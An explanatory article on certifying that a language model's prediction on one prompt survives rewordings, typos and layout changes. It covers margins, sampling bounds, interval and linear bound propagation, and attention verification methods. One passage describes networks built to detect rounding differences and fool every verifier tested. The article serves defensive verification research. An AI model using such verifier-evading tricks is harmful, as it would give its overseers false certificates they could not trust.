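# Certified robustness of a language model's prediction on a single prompt

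## What it means to certify one prediction

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that develops proofs about how a model behaves when its input changes slightly. A language model's input is a prompt, the text a person gives it. A perturbation is a change to the prompt that should leave the right answer as it was, such as a rewording, a typo or a different layout. Perturbations can still change the model's answer. The clean prompt is the prompt before any perturbation. A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the model's prediction on one particular prompt stays the same under every perturbation in a stated family.

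The approach comes from engineering, where verification means checking a system against a written specification. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) describe how researchers extended verification from ordinary software to image classifiers, and ask how far it can be applied to language models. For an image classifier, the specification is usually that every image within some small distance of a given image gets the same label. A specification for prompts takes more work to define because text has no obvious measure of distance, and because a language model outputs more text, so someone must first decide which part of that output counts as the prediction.

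### Logits and margins

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses short classification tasks. One prompt, for example, tells a five-sentence story about a pet parrot named Preacher. In the last sentence, the narrator says hello back and the parrot asks how the narrator is doing. The prompt offers two candidates for an earlier sentence: Preacher said hello when the narrator walked in (option 1), or he said hello but will never speak again (option 2). Option 1 is right because the parrot goes on talking.

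A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Zhou and colleagues stop at the first generated token and read the label from the logits of the tokens that stand for the possible answers. The margin is the correct label's logit minus that of its closest rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer is "1" and that "1" gets a logit of 14.2 and "2" gets 12.9. The model predicts option 1 with a margin of 1.3. A third option with a logit of 13.8 would shrink the margin to 0.4. If "2" had a logit of 15 instead, the margin would be −0.8 and the prediction would be wrong. With only two options, the usual conversion of logits into probabilities turns a margin of 1.3 into roughly 79% against 21%.

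Zhou and colleagues use a slightly different margin, which measures a distance. The last layer of the network computes the logit of label i as ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ, where x is a vector of internal features that the earlier layers have produced from the prompt, and wᵢ and bᵢ are fixed weights. For correct label y they define

ρ(x, y) = min over i ≠ y of [⟨w_y − wᵢ, x⟩ + (b_y − bᵢ)] / ‖w_y − wᵢ‖.

The numerator is the lead in logits defined earlier. Dividing it by the length of w_y − wᵢ gives the distance x would have to move for label i to tie with label y. The lead and the distance always have the same sign, but with several rival labels, the one with the smallest lead can be different from the one at the smallest distance.

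Someone might perturb the prompt by changing "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-", or by inserting an invisible zero-width character in the middle of "parrot". A human reader still sees the same story, but the network receives different tokens, so x changes, and so does the margin. The answer is still right as long as the margin stays above zero.

Huang and colleagues point out that language models can give different outputs for identical inputs, which most verification methods never had to handle. Much of this variation comes from software choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Comparing two logits also avoids this source of variation, because it doesn't require choosing a token.

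### How much small changes still cost

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project first posted in March and revised in October, tested whether the problem has faded as models improved. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks covering school and graduate science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, and applied 15 perturbations in four groups. The word-level group contains typos, dropped function words, stray spaces, and merged or split words. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the last group, GPT-4o rewords the question. The models could reason in free text before giving a letter between answer tags, so "prediction" has a looser meaning here than it does for the first-token logits above.

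The table gives accuracy on clean prompts, followed by the points lost to the most harmful perturbation in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
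| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models lose about as much to word-level noise as the open ones do. These averages are rough because they come from only six benchmarks. Resampling the benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's word-level loss and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude's. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably didn't show it at its best, and both models now have successors. But reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Claude worked through the questions step by step, its average loss under three of the word-level perturbations fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

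Some of these perturbations are not small. The default typo setting picks each word with probability one half. But even a trivial change, adding five quotation marks at either end of a prompt, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the loss may come from replies in which the scoring software found no valid answer.

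The perturbations may also have changed what some questions meant. To check, Romanou and colleagues had a judge model compare 2,400 pairs of original and perturbed questions, drawn from the four riskiest word-level changes. It found five pairs in which the change had destroyed something essential, for instance by splitting the phrase "greater than". Human annotators agreed with the judge on 94% of the labels they had in common.

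An average loss is a net figure. If GPT-5's accuracy falls by 9.3 points under typos, at least 9.3% of the questions (averaged over the benchmarks) went from right to wrong, and more if others went from wrong to right. The average doesn't show which questions these were, or whether a question the model got right with one set of typos would still be right with another. A certificate covers a specific prompt, under every change in the family or a known share of them.

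### Why testing is not proof

Suppose each word in a 20-word prompt can take five forms: the original and four alternatives, such as two synonyms, a common misspelling and a version in capitals. There are then 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, allowed prompts. Testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take around 3,000 years. A million tests would cover about one version in 95 million. Even if the model passes every test, it could still fail on an untested version, and an adversary needs to find only one such version.

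Testing becomes proof when it covers every version in the family, which is possible for small families. Suppose that at most two of the 20 words may change. Then there are 1 + 20·4 + 190·16 = 3,121 versions, and a computer can test them all in a few seconds. If up to five words may change, there are about 17 million versions, and testing them takes nearly five hours. The size of the family therefore matters a great deal, and we need a way to measure it.

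Two measures are common. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Compare "Preacher said hello" with some variants:

- "Preacher says hello" differs in one word, so the Hamming distance is 1 if the unit is the word. Counted in characters it is 2, because "said" and "says" differ in two places.
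- "Preacher sad hello" has lost a letter. The two texts no longer have the same number of characters, so there is no Hamming distance between them at that level. The edit distance is 1.
- "Then Preacher said" has three words, none of them where it was, which makes the Hamming distance 3. The edit distance is only 2: insert "Then" at the front, delete "hello" at the end.

Hamming distance suits synonym substitutions, because each word keeps its position. The invisible characters in the parrot prompt are insertions, so they require edit distance. The definition must state whether edits are counted in characters or tokens, because a single mistyped letter can change how the model's software splits a word into tokens, and one character edit may then be three token edits.

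Neither measure accounts for meaning. "Preacher never said hello" is one inserted word away from the original but states the opposite. A perturbation set therefore usually has restrictions beyond distance, such as a list of approved synonyms for each word. Choosing a good list takes judgement about language, which a certificate can't check because its proof takes the set as given.

### Two promises

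S(x) is the set of allowed versions of a prompt x, where x from here on denotes the prompt itself rather than its feature vector. A worst-case certificate guarantees that the margin is positive for every x′ in S(x), no matter who picks x′ or how hard they search for one that changes the prediction.

The other promise also needs a distribution D, a rule that generates perturbations at random, some more likely than others. A probabilistic certificate guarantees that if x′ is drawn from D, the prediction is correct with probability at least 1 − φ, where φ is the failure allowance. Zhou and colleagues give a guarantee of this form and set φ to 0.1 in their experiments, so the model may be wrong on up to one in ten random perturbations.

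A probabilistic certificate can be much weaker than a worst-case one. If a prompt has 95 trillion equally likely versions, a failure allowance of 0.1 permits wrong answers on 9.5 trillion of them. That may be fine for a person who occasionally mistypes a question, since they are fairly unlikely to hit one of those versions. But the certificate gives no protection against a spammer who rewrites a message until the filter lets it through, because the spammer isn't drawing from D. It also applies only to its own distribution, so a certificate for random typos doesn't cover a new layout. A worst-case certificate that the answer stays correct on S(x) does imply a probabilistic one, with φ = 0, for any distribution that stays inside S(x).

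The word "probabilistic" has a second use that causes confusion. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) contrasts the deterministic certificates of neural network verifiers with the probabilistic certificate of randomized smoothing, a method that replaces the model with a majority vote over its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. The smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within a radius, so it is a worst-case promise in the sense used here. It is called probabilistic because the vote is estimated from a sample, and the estimate may be wrong. A certificate can have either kind of uncertainty, or both.

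### Certified, refuted, undecided

An attempt to certify a worst-case guarantee for a prompt can end in three ways. The prompt is certified if there is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer, refuted if there is a known counterexample, and undecided if there is neither.

Some prompts remain undecided because many verifiers compute only a lower bound on the smallest margin in S(x). The sign of the exact smallest margin would decide every prompt, but computing it is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. A lower bound is faster to compute but can be too low to decide the question. If the smallest margin is 0.4, a bound of 0.1 proves the prompt robust, while a bound of −0.2 leaves it undecided even though it is robust.

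*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two properties for verifiers that answer true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it never misses a true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. The paper also gives a more realistic example of a complete but unsound procedure, which searches for counterexamples on the deployed model and declares the input robust if it finds none. It is complete because a robust input has no counterexamples to find, and unsound because the search can miss counterexamples that exist. A lot of robustness testing works this way.

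Papers differ on whether a false alarm violates completeness or soundness. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), completeness requires that every reported violation be real and that the solver never return "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness. The choice makes little difference, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it.

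*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier settles every case given unlimited time, but with a time limit it leaves some undecided, just like an incomplete verifier. Extending the limit lets it settle more of them, so an "undecided" result depends on the method and the time allowed as much as on the prompt.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules for an annual competition between neural network verifiers. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150, so a tool that is less than about 94% sure of its answer does better to abstain. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it with a counterexample, which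 the organisers run through a reference program. Since 2026, the counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the permitted set. Earlier editions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly looser version of it.

False certificates are much harder to catch. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier may be sound in theory but have a bug in its code, and that its output won't reveal the bug if nobody knows a counterexample. Szász and colleagues found a problem that would remain even in bug-free code. Proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In ordinary double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such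 differences and switch to other behaviour in a chosen computing environment, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. The concern is smaller for a model that wasn't designed to deceive, but a certificate that rests on a margin of 0.000001 still deserves some suspicion.

A sound certificate can cover a wrong answer. In the formulation of Szász and colleagues, the verifier has to show that every nearby input gets the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct. If the model picks option 2 for the parrot story under every allowed perturbation, that prediction is perfectly stable. Romanou and colleagues account for such cases by splitting the variation in correctness into two parts. Questions that a model gets wrong under all perturbations count towards difficulty, and only those that flip between right and wrong count as brittleness. The margin defined above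 avoids the problem because it uses the true label, which must be known, and is negative whenever the answer is wrong.

### What a sample of random copies can prove

The probabilistic guarantee is convenient because sampling can establish it. We draw N perturbed copies of the parrot prompt independently from D, run the model on each, and count the correct answers. If k are correct, k/N is a reasonable estimate of the success rate, but it may be too high, so a certificate needs a lower bound that rarely exceeds the true rate.

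C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard construction in 1934. It works backwards from the result. For any supposed success rate p, one can calculate the probability of getting k or more correct answers out of N. The lower p is, the smaller that probability. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which it equals a chosen error level δ, that is, the solution of

Σ (from j = k to N) C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ.

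Any lower rate would make the observed result less likely than δ. The bound then holds with confidence 1 − δ.

If the model is right on all N copies, only the term pᴺ is left in the sum, and setting it equal to δ gives the bound δ^(1/N). With N = 29 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 0.902. So if the model is right on all 29 copies, we can say with 95% confidence that it is right on at least 90% of perturbations drawn from D. If the true rate were 90%, the probability of 29 correct answers out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, about 4.7%, which is below δ = 0.05. With 28 copies the bound is 0.899, just under 90%.

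With 28 correct out of 29, the bound drops to about 84.7%, and the prompt no longer qualifies for φ = 0.1. One wrong copy would refute the worst-case promise, but the probabilistic promise allows some failures, and one in 29 is well within the limit. The prompt is therefore undecided until a larger sample is tested, and 46 copies with one error would be enough for it to qualify. With ten errors in 29, one could fairly call the probabilistic promise refuted, because a result that bad would turn up less than once in a thousand attempts if the true failure rate were 10% or less.

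The number of copies needed doesn't depend on how many perturbations exist, so the same 29 copies are enough for a set of 3,000 versions or 95 trillion. Testing them requires no access to the inside of the model. The number needed rises as the failure allowance φ shrinks. At 95% confidence and with no errors, φ = 0.01 takes 299 copies and φ = 0.001 takes 2,995. No finite number of independent draws brings φ to zero, so sampling the original model can't deliver a worst-case certificate.

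The calculation is valid only if the copies are independent draws from the same D that the certificate names and the tester fixes N beforehand. Someone who keeps drawing fresh batches of 29 until every copy in one is correct will certify almost anything. Even a tester who follows these rules will issue some false certificates, because 95% confidence describes the procedure over many uses and guarantees nothing about a particular prompt. Of 1,000 prompts with true success rates just under 90%, about 47 would pass the test of 29. In verification terms, the method is only "probably sound". A smaller δ makes false certificates rarer and requires fairly few extra copies. At δ = 0.001, the same 90% claim takes 66 correct copies instead of 29.

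## Computing bounds on the model's scores for every allowed change

Unlike random testing, computing bounds can certify a prediction against every allowed change to the prompt, but it requires the network's weights. A program starts with a description of all the allowed inputs and follows the network's arithmetic through each layer to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the prediction is certified for that prompt. If it is negative, the prediction may still be robust, but the method hasn't proved it.

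The computation starts with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. Replacing a word with a synonym replaces one list with another, so the allowed words at one position are a few points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### A box around the words

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values it could take. The first intervals come from the embeddings of the allowed words and together form a box. For each layer, IBP uses the box for the layer's input to compute a box for its output.

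Consider a toy sentiment classifier that reads a single word with a two-number embedding. The clean word is "good", at (2, 1), and the allowed replacements are "fine", at (1, 1.5), and "great", at (3, 2). The smallest box around all three has x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The hidden layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to get h₁ and h₂. The score for "positive" is 2h₁ and the score for "negative" is h₁ + h₂. The box moves through the network like this:

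1. z₁ is lowest when both inputs are lowest, so it lies in [2, 5]. z₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ highest, so it lies in [−1, 2].
2. ReLU leaves the first interval alone and cuts the second to [0, 2].
3. The positive score lies in [4, 10] and the negative score in [2, 7].

A certificate requires the correct label's lowest score to exceed the rival's highest. Here the correct label's lowest score is 4 and the rival's highest is 7, so the lower bound on the margin is −3 and the word stays undecided. But the classifier gets all three words right, with margins of 2 for "good", 2.5 for "fine" and 4 for "great".

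The box became too wide in the last step. A positive score of 4 requires h₁ = 2, while a negative score of 7 requires h₁ = 5, and no input produces both. The usual fix is to bound the difference between the scores, h₁ − h₂, directly. IBP then gives a lower bound of 2 − 2 = 0, which is better than −3 but still not positive. The true smallest margin anywhere in the box is 2. The remaining error comes from the hidden layer, where h₁ = 2 requires x₁ = 1 but h₂ = 2 requires x₁ = 3. IBP combines these incompatible values because intervals record the range of each number but not which values occur together.

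With only three candidate words, testing all three would be easier than using the box. The box is useful for long prompts, such as the 20-word prompt with five forms per word, which had 95 trillion versions. IBP covers them all with roughly as much computation as running the model twice.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can become very loose in deep networks. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the half-widths r of the box become |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Because this removes the minus signs, errors can't cancel. For example, applying a layer that outputs (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 twice gives back the original input, but IBP widens a square box by a factor of √2 each time. After 12 such layers, the output equals the original input, but the box is 64 times too wide. After 24, it is 4,096 times too wide.

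### The first certificates for text

Two papers brought IBP from image classifiers to text in 2019. One of them, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, lets every word in the input change to a similar one. It builds intervals from the embeddings of the allowed words and carries them through the network to the training loss, where the upper end of the interval is a worst-case loss. IBP's bounds can be loose on an ordinary network, so the method also trains the network to reduce this worst-case loss, which makes the bounds much tighter.

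*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covers character swaps for text classifiers that read characters and synonym substitutions for those that read words. It first describes the allowed inputs as a simplex, the shape whose corners are the allowed substitutions, and then uses intervals. Its specially trained classifiers were quick to verify and about as accurate on unaltered text as ordinary ones.

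Both approaches depend on training the model to suit the verifier, so they are of little use for certifying an existing model. They also worked best on shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, an early language model from Google, and got no usable result because the intervals grew exponentially with depth.

### Lines instead of boxes

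Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals lose. For each quantity in the network, the program stores two linear functions of the inputs, one that never exceeds the quantity and one that never falls below it. The program can carry these functions through additions and multiplications by fixed weights without error, so it has to approximate only the nonlinear steps. A Lipschitz certificate, by contrast, keeps only a single limit on how fast the scores can change.

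For a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the best upper line runs from zero at l to u at u:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower line, any αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid.

In the toy classifier, z₁ is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ with no error. For z₂ in [−1, 2] the upper line gives h₂ ≤ ⅔(z₂ + 1). The margin is then

h₁ − h₂ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = ⅓x₁ + (5/3)x₂ − ⅔.

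The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 4/3. Because this is positive, linear relaxation certifies the word that IBP could not. It succeeds because x₁ appears in both hidden units and its contributions partly cancel. The bound is still 2/3 below the true minimum of 2. This gap is the distance between the line and the ReLU at that point.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to whole networks. Its successor α-CROWN also searches for good values of α.

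### Why attention is harder

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer relies on attention to move information between tokens. An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is

sᵢⱼ = ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ), and the head outputs the average of the values under these weights.

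An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by known weights, and linear formulas can represent this exactly. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the prompt, so the network multiplies one uncertain number by another. Softmax then exponentiates and divides the results to produce attention weights, which are also uncertain, and the network multiplies these by the uncertain values.

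Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The graph of their product is a saddle, and a linear upper bound is a flat plane that stays on or above it. Two natural candidates are q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1. Each touches the saddle along two edges of the square and is far above it at the corner where the other two edges meet. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, while the first plane equals 3. An attention score sums one such product for every coordinate of the query and key, 64 of them in GPT-2 small, and bounding each product adds its own error.

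*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the 2020 work of Shi and colleagues as the foundation for verifying transformers. Shi and colleagues used the first of the two planes for every product. For softmax, they bounded the exponential and the division with lines and treated what remained as another product. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes, shapes that represent how several numbers vary together, and aimed to make certification both faster and more precise.

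### Choosing a better plane for each product

Liu and colleagues start from the fact that both planes are valid, so the lower of the two is always the better upper bound. Unfortunately, "the lower of two planes" is a bent surface. A program that carried it forward would have to handle exponentially more pieces as the layers went by. Their solution is to write the minimum of two numbers a and b as

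min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αx gives (1 − α)a + αb, which is again a plane. Setting α = 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues used, and α = 1 gives the other one. In the example above, α = ½ gives a constant upper bound of 1, which exceeds the product by at most 2, whereas either original plane could exceed it by 4. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

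The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The fast version sets α to 0 or 1 for each product, using a rule of thumb that compares the areas of excess. The slow version adjusts all the α values by gradient descent and stops as soon as the bound on the margin becomes positive.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on sentiment classifiers for film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and Yelp reviews. The classifiers were transformers with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a smaller, four-layer version of BERT. The perturbation changes the embedding of one word, and the total change across its coordinates is at most ε. For each of 140 tasks per model, they searched for the largest ε that each method could certify.

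The new bounds hardly helped with one layer. With six layers, the quick version certified a radius up to 1.8 times that of the older method, and the slow version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the best ratio was about 2.7. Typical gains were smaller. Liu and colleagues report only radii, so it's unclear how many more prompts the new bounds would certify at a fixed radius. One supplementary test suggests there may be few. On the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the slow version raised the bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A better softmax bound from earlier work raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%.

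The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certified ε for one SST task, on two NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards.

| Model | Single plane (Shi and colleagues) | BuFFeT, quick | BuFFeT, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

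The slow version takes 65 to 97 times as long as the single-plane method on these models. This ratio doesn't grow with depth, but the single-plane method itself became eleven times slower when the depth doubled from three layers to six, so the slow version's running time also grows quickly. This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion, based on the stable ratio, that the method should scale to more complex models.

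### Solving the softmax step exactly

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) addresses the next step, where scores become attention weights aⱼ. The verifier already has an interval for each score and a coefficient cⱼ for how much each unit of attention to token j adds to the margin. It then needs the smallest value of Σ cⱼaⱼ that the intervals allow.

Earlier verifiers put general-purpose bounds on the softmax before bringing in the coefficients. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve the combined problem exactly. If all scores but one stay fixed, the weighted average moves in only one direction as the remaining score rises, so it is smallest when every score is at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens. Sorting the tokens by coefficient reduces these to K + 1, because the worst case gives the highest scores to the tokens with the smallest coefficients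 and the lowest scores to the rest.

Suppose three tokens have coefficients −1, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 2. The four candidates are:

- all scores low: (−1 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 0.67
- the first high: (−2 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.25
- the first two high: (−2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.40
- all high: (−2 + 2 + 4)/6 ≈ 0.67

The exact minimum is 0.25. Bounding each attention weight separately gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 and a worst case of −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.1. That case can't occur because its weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 sum to 0.9 rather than 1.

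No sound method that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients can give a tighter bound. The experiments, however, used small image classifiers with one attention layer, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. Each pixel could change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 16 patches, the exact bound raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at ε = 0.03. With 49 patches, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. Certification was much harder with all ten digits, where the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9% at ε = 0.02.

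The gains shrank again once the network had other parts that needed bounds. With a full transformer block on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a hybrid of CROWN and the new bound certified 14.0% of images at ε = 0.02, compared with 5.6% for CROWN alone. The classifier labelled 70.8% of the images correctly. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.01, the certified share rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

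Sorting the tokens takes almost no time. In a full block trained on handwritten digits, the hybrid took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN, and nearly all the extra time went into preparing the intervals and coefficients. On isolated attention blocks, the new method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 for α-CROWN, with similar overall success. α-CROWN did better in one setting with a more complicated block, where it certified 41.0%, compared with 33.7% for the new method.

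### Which part of attention is the hard part?

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that transformers are much harder to verify than older networks because of softmax attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key instead. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's own result tends to support Ataei's view, since it shows that softmax is easy to handle once the scores have independent intervals. Ataei proves that when a query and a key both vary within boxes, deciding whether a head's output can pass a threshold is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, there is also no fast method that always approximates the output to within 1/200 of its range once the score between the two tokens can move by one or two units.

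These theorems describe the worst case for specially built heads, and trained heads may be easier cases. Ataei therefore tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The goal was to bound how far a head's output could move along one chosen direction when every token vector it reads, including the one that supplies the query, can move within a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of that vector's length.

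His method treats each product of two unknowns as a new unknown and arranges all of them in one large matrix. For any real input, this matrix is positive semidefinite. Requiring this rules out many combinations that no input could produce, such as h₁ = 2 together with h₂ = 2 in the toy classifier. An optimisation program then finds the largest output that the remaining combinations allow. As the radius shrinks, the error of this bound falls with the square of the radius.

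The table shows how far each method's bound exceeded the worst output a search found, as a fraction of how far the output actually moves. The figures are medians over 720 cases, each with five tokens in view.

| Radius (share of token length) | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
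| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

IBP's bounds were useless here at every radius. CROWN's were decent for tiny changes, but at 1% they overshot by twice the true range, while the conic method's overshot by a tenth of it. The conic method was tighter than both versions of CROWN in every case, but it was much slower. It took a median of 22 seconds, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 seconds for CROWN, and its time rose to 115 seconds with nine tokens in view and 382 seconds with 13.

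Ataei's bounds don't certify any predictions, so there is no certified fraction to report. Each bound covers a single attention head, but GPT-2 small adds up the outputs of 144 heads and passes them through further layers before it produces a logit.

### Balls and real words

Both Liu et al. and Ataei perturb token embeddings within a ball, which is a strange way to represent a change of wording. A model given text receives only embeddings from its own vocabulary, and a ball around one of these contains infinitely many points but may not contain the embedding of any other word.

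The toy classifier has this problem if we measure distance as Liu and colleagues do, by adding up the changes in each coordinate. The point (2, 0) lies at distance 1 from "good", and the two scores tie there at 4, so no sound verifier can certify a ball of radius 1 or more around "good". Any ball that a verifier could certify therefore excludes both synonyms, since "fine" lies at distance 1.5 and "great" at distance 2. The box around the three words avoided the problem because it did not extend to x₂ = 0.

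A verifier can also fail on a ball because of a point like (2, 0) that no text produces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining their bounds with earlier methods that draw boxes around sets of meaningful words. Their experiments don't do this, so a threefold gain in ε doesn't imply protection against three times as many synonyms, and it might not add protection against any.

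Restricting changes to real words can make the problem easier. Ataei shows that if each token has an explicit list of candidates, a program can quickly find the exact worst case for one attention head. With the query word fixed, the head's output along the chosen direction is Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is token j's query–key score and hⱼ is its contribution. This output exceeds a target λ when Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. Each term in that sum depends on a single word, so the program can find the worst candidate for each word separately and add up the results. It adjusts λ to converge on the exact worst case, and repeats the search for each candidate of the query word. For 20 words with five forms each, the program computes about 500 query–key scores instead of checking 95 trillion prompts.

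The shortcut works for a head in the first layer. From the second layer on, every token's vector already depends on the other words, so it can have as many possible values as there are allowed prompts.

### How far the bounds scale

The largest complete language transformers in the 2026 experiments are the six-layer classifiers of Liu and colleagues. They use vectors of 512 numbers throughout, and their layers hold about 9.4 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the earlier table of accuracy losses, has around 850 times as many parameters. The six-layer models are also simpler, since they normalise their vectors without the usual division by the standard deviation and output one of only two labels. The experiments change only one word at a time.

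Exact verification becomes impractical much sooner. Branch-and-bound methods split the input set into smaller pieces until they can decide each one, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran one such verifier on attention blocks with four tokens, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. It took 268 to 395 seconds on average and certified fewer cases than their own method did in a fraction of a second (50.0% against 62.5% in one setting, 29.2% against 50.0% in another). An exact method based on integer programming exists, but only for transformers that replace softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax, and Liu and colleagues describe it as less scalable.

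Relaxed methods can also need a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small, the matrix in the conic method has about 193 rows per prompt token, so a 1,000-token prompt would need some 37 billion entries, or about 300 gigabytes, for a single head. Ataei proposes a sparser version that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but he hasn't measured how much accuracy it loses.

Faster computers would shorten the computation but would not tighten the bounds, and loose bounds are probably the more serious obstacle. The bounds get looser as the prompt gets longer. In a test on synthetic attention rows, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16 and none out of 600 with 32. The average margin under their strongest attack was still slightly positive at 32 tokens, so many of those cases were likely robust even though the method could not certify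 them.

The bounds also get looser with depth, because methods like CROWN bound one operation at a time and add up worst cases that can't all happen together. For the variance inside layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the six-layer models simplify, Ataei calculates that bounding each coordinate separately overstates the effect by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small. For the curved part of a whole GPT-2 block, which no linear formula captures, his analysis predicts a median overestimate of 140 times, and the bounds CROWN produced at small radii were somewhat looser than predicted. The curved part is a small share of the total when the perturbation is tiny, but changing a word is a larger perturbation, and the looseness accumulates over the blocks of a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

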